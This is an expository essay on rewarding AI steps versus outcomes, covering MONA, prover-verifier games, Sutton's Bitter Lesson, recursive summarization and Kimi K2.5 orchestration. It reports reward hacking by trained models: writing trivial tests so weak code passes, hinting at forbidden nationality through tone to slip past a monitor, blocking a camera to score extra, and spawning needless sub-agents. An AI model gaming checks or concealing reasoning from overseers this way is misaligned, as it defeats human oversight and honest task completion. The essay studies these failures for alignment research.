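*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that learning from a single grade at the end often doesn't require far more data than learning from a grade for every step, even though step grades contain more information. In its setting, the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, and can then use any method designed for step rewards.

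The danger is that the estimated rewards fit the recorded attempts but are wrong for a new strategy. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences, so a random player produces any particular one about once in a million attempts. But if only the step number matters for the reward, the same player makes any particular choice at a given step half the time. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual choices is enough. The error in a strategy's estimated total reward is at most roughly

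H<sup>3/2</sup> · √(C · log(K/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C is how many times more often the new strategy makes some choice than the recorded attempts did, which is 2 in the example. If C compared whole sequences instead of single choices, it would be about a million. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithms, not a lack of information in the results.

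This is less reassuring for language models, because a model's situation includes everything it has written so far. Two attempts therefore rarely pass through the same situation, and C can be as large as it is for whole sequences. Feedback on steps has the same problem, so the two methods remain comparable, but neither has a useful guarantee.

The conclusion also changes when the learner has to explore and collect its own data, because learning from outcomes can then take far more attempts than learning from step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many problems. But it also describes a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward. With step rewards, the number grows only with about d².

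In both papers, the step rewards are the true parts of the final reward. But an overseer's endorsement is a prediction and may be wrong, so these theorems don't measure what a developer loses by rewarding only the steps that someone understands.

Developers can also calculate step scores from results. A fixed policy finishes the task many times from just after the step, and a program compares the average result with the policy's expected result before the step. The difference is the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that training on these advantages leads to the same best strategy as training on results, whichever policy finishes the task.

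Using the expected result without subtracting anything from it can fail. Suppose one opening move earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing immediately and 0.9 at the next step. A program that adds up the expected results from each step counts the 0.9 twice, for a total of 1.8, and wrongly chooses the second move.

Step scores of this kind resemble process supervision, but they depend on what happens after the step, and nobody has to understand why the step works. They therefore avoid the drawback of requiring human endorsement, but also lose the protection it provides.

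### How MONA changes the objective

MONA, the method that rewards a step for its immediate result and its expected usefulness, rules out such scores. In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …]

The first term is the immediate reward, and the rest is the average of all later rewards. The discount γ, a number no greater than 1, can make distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximize

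r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a)

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later.

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an unwanted strategy that earns a high reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the step that set up the hack, which makes the agent more likely to take that step again. Under MONA, that step earns nothing extra when the hack succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent acting under MONA's objective can't gain by influencing later situations or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent can gain by influencing all of them.

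MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and the proof covers only what training rewards. A model that has already acquired a harmful goal might pursue it anyway.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first test environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. Passing all the tests earns a reward of 1. Another copy of the model grades the tests for correctness, but not for how many cases they cover, and this grade adds up to 0.1. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and that the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then rewards the test-writing step with 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA gives that step 0.1 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

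After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. MONA earned a lower reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating, so using MONA had no real downside in this case. The size of the benefit may not carry over to normal use, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

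The second environment uses artificial loan applications. The model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. It earns 1 if its decision matches the recorded one and −1 if not. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicts 70% of the decisions and nationality predicts all of them. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while one that uses it can earn 1.

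With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

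MONA can therefore lose up to 0.6 per application here. The designers had forbidden the use of nationality, so they lose nothing they wanted. But the loss would have been just as large if the hidden information had been legitimate and the overseer had failed to see its value.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still only hinted at it. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, a model may learn to hide part of its reasoning even when nobody penalizes it for being open.

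The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simulation in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a 4-by-4 grid. Its designers want only one box in the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent that pushes in one box after six moves gets 0.94. If it first blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes, taking 20 moves in total, it gets 1.80.

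Agents that optimized their rewards over many moves learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. Agents needed to look a few moves further ahead to do the task well, but at some lookahead lengths they still succeeded without blocking the camera. In another run, an agent that always cheated at the start learned to stop when trained with MONA. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just making an agent less likely to discover the cheat.

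Farquhar and colleagues also report an unsuccessful fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### When MONA loses performance

Short-sighted training can still produce an optimal agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does so if the overseer's approval equals the average of V\*(s′), the total reward that the best possible strategy would earn from the next situation, s′. The highest-scoring action is then the one with the best combination of immediate and later reward, which is the action an optimal agent would choose.

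The loss in performance comes from mistakes in the overseer's predictions, as when the rater undervalued an unfamiliar treatment plan. But in Go, for example, if overseers who play imperfectly can accurately predict how well they would do from each position, an agent that always chooses the move with the best predicted result will play at least as well as they do, and probably better.

Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when outcome measurements are unreliable and people don't trust their own ability to judge the agent's steps. When the measurements are exact, as in Go, any reward lost by using MONA means worse performance.

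A developer might try to reduce the loss by giving the overseer an accurate simulator, but this can bring the hacks back. In a version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. This simulation showed which summaries led to a high reward but not why. The frozen copy responded to the summary's tone, so the agent again learned to hint at nationality.

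To safely reduce the disadvantage of rewarding only endorsed steps, the overseer therefore has to understand more about why a step is useful, not just predict the score better. Amplification tries to achieve this, but these experiments didn't test the two together.

### Approval from a learned model

In most practical uses, approval would have to come from a model that imitates the overseer, since people can't judge every step of a long training run. Heath (2026) tried this on the box-pushing task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Two small models learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to blocking the camera. The approval for an action was the predicted probability of the intended behavior minus the predicted probability of blocking the camera.

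| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath confirmed the published contrast between ordinary training and exact approval using results that Google DeepMind had released, without repeating those training runs. The figures for learned approval come from a new run of only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. If each step is one move, as seems likely, the new agent had time for only about 30 full-length games.

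An agent that hardly ever finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat. In this game, an agent that never scores loses 0.5 over the full 50 moves, and Heath's best run averaged −0.363, so it probably spent most games wandering around. The result is weak evidence both that learned approval is safe and that it must reduce performance this much. Heath acknowledges that longer training might improve the agent's performance or make the cheating reappear. To separate the effect of learned approval from that of short training, researchers would need to compare learned and exact approval over the same number of training steps, and repeat each run several times.

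### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

A developer can also reward the final answer but require a solution that a weaker judge can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy this requirement loses on grade-school mathematics. They also found that training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder for people to check.

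One alternative trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model earns rewards in one role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in another for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats. As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones.

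The honest model was less accurate than a model trained only to give right answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. This is a clear example of lost capability, since neither model could earn rewards for wrong answers. But the result comes from one training method on easy problems, so it doesn't establish how large the loss would be elsewhere.

One way to avoid the loss would be to let one model find the answer and train another to rewrite the solution so that a weaker judge can check it. The first model could then keep its full accuracy. This should work well for a mathematical proof but less well for a plan, because the rewritten version might leave out why the first model chose the plan.

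### Strategies that nobody understands

None of these experiments tests strategies that no human could understand. Christiano and colleagues could write programs to split every question in their tasks, the mathematics problems had known answers, and Farquhar and colleagues designed the loan and box-pushing tasks around cheats they knew. The loan and box-pushing results show how well MONA avoids strategies that people would reject if they understood them, but not how many excellent strategies it would miss.

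To measure that loss, researchers need a task with an exact score and an agent that can become much better than its overseer. They could train a Go program with MONA, using approval from amateur players, and compare its strength with that of a program trained on wins. They could then repeat the experiment with overseers who have more time and AI assistance to find out how much of the loss better oversight recovers.

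## Whether human-designed structure loses as computing power grows

Rewarding only the steps that humans endorse might reduce capability slightly in today's models and much more in later ones. The history of AI gives some reason to expect this, because more general methods have repeatedly outperformed those built on human ideas as computers became cheaper.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have proved far more effective than methods that rely on human knowledge. He gives four main examples:

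- Many chess researchers tried to use people's understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Success came about 20 years later than in chess, from search combined with a value function learned through self-play.
- In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation.
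- Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern neural networks learn what to look for and perform much better, with only a few general assumptions built in.

Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Adding human knowledge is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off. A breakthrough then comes from search or learning, the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computing power.

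Sutton explains this partly by how researchers work. Computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so adding knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period it grows enormously, but by then the researchers have committed to their approach, and the added knowledge has made their programs too complicated to benefit fully from the growth. Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

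Sutton's conclusion requires both that computing gets cheaper and that built-in knowledge slows a program's later improvement. Suppose a program based on expert knowledge scores 60 and gains 2 points whenever its computing power doubles, while a general learning program scores 20 and gains 6. After ten doublings both score 80, and from then on the general program leads. If both gained 6 points per doubling, the expert program would always stay 40 points ahead.

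Stockfish fits the pattern well, since its developers eventually deleted its handwritten evaluation. But Sutton's four examples all have clear tests of success, unlike tasks such as designing a transit system. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Sutton's examples support the soft reading. Sutton said in 2025 that the lesson describes a particular 70 years and doesn't necessarily apply to the next 70.

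### From chess programs to amplification

A critic who uses the lesson against amplification must also assume that splitting questions the way people do builds in what Sutton calls "how we think we think". If every sub-question has to make sense to a person, the AI might be limited to human ways of solving problems, just as early vision programs were limited to looking for edges.

Ought supports process supervision but took this danger seriously. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes the history of machine learning as "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". When developers adjust all the parts of a system together to raise a single score, the parts gradually stop doing the jobs that people gave them. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, has three neural networks, one of which appears to predict how a game will continue. But DeepMind trained the networks together, so this one need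 not represent the game in a way a person would recognize.

Sutton's argument against human-designed structure applies only partly to amplification. Vision researchers built edge detection into their programs, and the programs couldn't discard it. In amplification, an overseer can abandon a bad way of splitting questions, and the better-informed overseers of later rounds may find ways that no unaided person would think of. A fixed rule for splitting questions is much closer to what Sutton criticizes.

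Amplification also uses both of the methods that Sutton favors, search and learning, and Christiano relied on this when he told Wei Dai that amplification could be as creative as reinforcement learning. On this view, people supply the goal and the model learns the skill. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the bitter lesson is wrong* takes Sutton's lesson to be about methods that use large amounts of computation, and gives AlphaGo's combination of tree search and learning as an example. People designed that combination, but it became more useful as computers improved.

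The best reply is Silver and Sutton's ceiling argument, because an overseer who judges steps in advance sets a goal and also limits which strategies earn a reward. In his 2019 essay, Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". This objection is strongest when people must approve every step, and weaker when they judge a finished answer with a lot of AI help.

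Human time is another limit, since it doesn't get cheaper as computers do. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, thought it plausible that developers should use their limited human supervision to describe the desired outcome better, rather than to improve complicated processes made of separate parts. This seems reasonable where people can describe the outcome well, but it doesn't help with results that only look good.

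### What Sutton thinks of language models

Developers who used amplification today would probably start from a language model. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that whether such models are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question. They use massive computation, but they also build in human knowledge and may run out of human data. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

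Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge is not bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people become locked into the human-knowledge approach.

AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, fits Sutton's view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is harder to reconcile with it, because R1-Zero started from a language model and then made large gains in mathematics from rewards for correct answers. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case, more like planning than like learning how the world works. His prediction could still be right about other tasks, but R1-Zero shows that starting from human knowledge doesn't prevent a model from improving rapidly through rewards for results.

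### Summarizing books in pieces

OpenAI tested decomposed oversight by training versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). Christiano was one of the researchers.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. Its input could also include earlier summaries from the same level, which gave some context on the story so far.

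People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. Each summary received its own reward, and people judged it only against the text the model had been given, which could itself consist of summaries. People therefore chose how to split the task and set the goal, while the model learned to summarize.

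Wu and colleagues estimate that each example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect without splitting the books, because someone would have had to read a whole book. Learning from comparisons worked better than imitation alone once there was enough data. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 human-written summaries and 10,000 comparisons significantly outperformed one trained on 20,000 summaries. People could also make comparisons three times as fast as they could write summaries.

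To test the models, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average and often read like a list of events.

Splitting the books into passages directly caused some of the errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Information spread thinly across a book is even harder to keep. Suppose ten small signs of a character's resentment appear in different passages, and each has a 10% chance of getting into a summary. Someone who read the whole book could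 notice all ten, but on average only one would get into a summary, and the chance that two or more would is only about 26%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that task decomposition "could be fundamentally limiting". Mistakes built up from level to level, and training on every level worked no better than training on only the lowest two levels from the start of each book. They thought that learning how to split the task might help, but doubted that it would solve every problem.

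Their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had to split the books. At 600 tokens per passage, an average book comes to about 120,000 tokens, which fits into the 272,000 tokens that OpenAI's later model GPT-5 can read at once. A model that reads the whole chapter has the information it needs to recognize an invitation to dance. More computing power has therefore removed one reason for splitting books, much as Sutton would expect. The other reason remains, because a person who hasn't read the book still needs help to judge a summary.

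### Models that call themselves

A model that can read a whole text may not use it well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a method that lets a model decide how to divide a text. A program stores the text outside the model and gives the model the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, calls a language model on the parts it chooses, and combines the answers.

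In one test, OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a roughly 131,000-token list of questions and then count or compare the results. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the whole list and 56.0 when it could call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on parts of it. The average cost per task rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

The difference was much larger in a version that requires comparing pairs of entries. A list of 1,000 entries has almost half a million pairs. On an input of only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 by itself and 58.0 with calls to GPT-5-mini, at about twice the cost. A model can use judgement to classify the entries one at a time, and ordinary code can then compare all the pairs without mistakes.

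Some of the method's benefits come from storing the text outside the model, not from the extra calls. On Zhang and colleagues' questions about 1,000 documents, the recursive method scored 91.3, while OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0 when given the documents in a file. On OOLONG, though, the method needed the extra calls. Without them, GPT-5 scored 36.0, lower than when it read the whole list.

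Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of connected parts. They compared the model alone, the model with recursive calls, and the model with both recursive calls and hints from people about how to split the problems.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
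| With recursive calls | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| With recursive calls and hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

When the model chose its own way of splitting the problems, it did much better in chess and logic but much worse in mathematics and computer science. The hints reversed those losses. This is encouraging for amplification because it shows that people's knowledge of how to divide a problem can still help a strong model. Sutton would also expect this result in the short term. To test whether the advantage lasts, researchers could repeat the experiment with stronger models and see whether the hints help less.

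Training already seems able to replace some of this advice. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to find and reproduce passages in long texts. The training texts had 64,000 tokens and two target passages, but the model also improved on texts with a million tokens and eight target passages. But recursion doesn't help every model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two open models and reports that they could reason more than necessary and make redundant calls, which took a great deal of extra time and computation.

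### Learning from results how to divide work

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further and trained a model to manage copies of itself. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "orchestrator" that can do a task alone or create sub-agents to work on parts of it at the same time. The sub-agents are earlier versions of the model that stay fixed while the orchestrator is trained. Moonshot AI did this because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their parts well.

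The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ · r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ · r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

The last term, r<sub>perf</sub>, measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task. The other two are temporary bonuses. The first, r<sub>parallel</sub>, rewards creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But that bonus alone can teach the orchestrator to create many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, a form of reward hacking. Moonshot AI therefore added r<sub>finish</sub>, which rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. It gradually reduced the weights on the two bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so that only r<sub>perf</sub> remained by the end.

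Moonshot AI also limited how long a task could take, measured in what it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (steps by the orchestrator + steps by the slowest sub-agent)

The sum covers every stage of the task. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to divide 30 steps of work among three sub-agents. If each gets ten steps, the stage takes 11 critical steps. If one gets 28 and the others get one each, it takes 29. The limit therefore favors dividing the work evenly rather than using many sub-agents.

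On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the system's accuracy rose from 60.6% with a single agent to 78.4% with sub-agents. Part of this gain probably came from keeping each agent's history short. A single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room reached 74.9%, only 3.5 percentage points below the system with sub-agents. On WideSearch, another search test, sub-agents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

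Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes up to 100 sub-agents working "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". People still designed the reward bonuses and chose training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time, but they didn't tell the orchestrator how to split any particular task.

Evidence from other systems is limited. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other public industrial system in its survey whose developers explicitly say they trained the orchestrator this way. In a smaller academic example, *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to divide mathematics problems among tools and larger models. The model was first trained to imitate attempts that reached a correct answer, and then trained with reinforcement learning.

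A model that divides work more often doesn't necessarily divide it well. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model tested but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided waiting and repeated work.

### A useful split may not be one that people would endorse

These systems show that decomposition can improve performance, but they use it for different purposes:

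| System | Who decides how to split the task | What people judge or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | People, through a fixed program | Each summary, compared with its own source text |
| GPT-5 with recursive calls | The model, following general instructions | No training for splitting; researchers score final answers |
| Kimi K2.5 | The trained orchestrator | The final result, with temporary bonuses for using sub-agents |

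Only the book experiment is an example of decomposed oversight. Kimi K2.5 also divides its work, but it learned to do so through outcome-based reinforcement learning. Its orchestrator can learn to ask a sub-question because asking it tends to raise the final score, even if nobody would have thought the question relevant. Kimi K2.5's success therefore shows that dividing work is useful, but it doesn't show that a system would do as well if it could divide work only in ways people approve of.

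A learned split may still be easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network, because the orchestrator writes its instructions in ordinary language and the fixed sub-agents can't learn a private code along with it. But in the loan experiment with a frozen copy of the model, the writer still learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through tone. An orchestrator could similarly learn wording that influences its sub-agents in ways a human reader would miss.

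The results sub-agents send back can also hide problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models in which a copy solves its part separately and returns only the answer. This keeps the main model's text short, but the main model doesn't receive the steps that led to the answer. Sutton raised a related concern in his interview with Patel. He wasn't sure whether a future AI should use extra computing power to improve itself or to send out copies that learn something and report back. He warned that the information they brought back could contain viruses or hidden goals that changed the AI receiving it.

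Developers could combine human judgement with learning from results. In one design that Ought describes, people supervise how a system extracts and summarizes information, but the system learns which web searches to make from the ratings of its final answers. People can check whether each extract supports the answer without having to understand or endorse the search strategy, where unfamiliar ideas may be most valuable. The system could still learn to search for evidence that makes a wrong answer look convincing, and people would notice only if they also looked for what it had left out.
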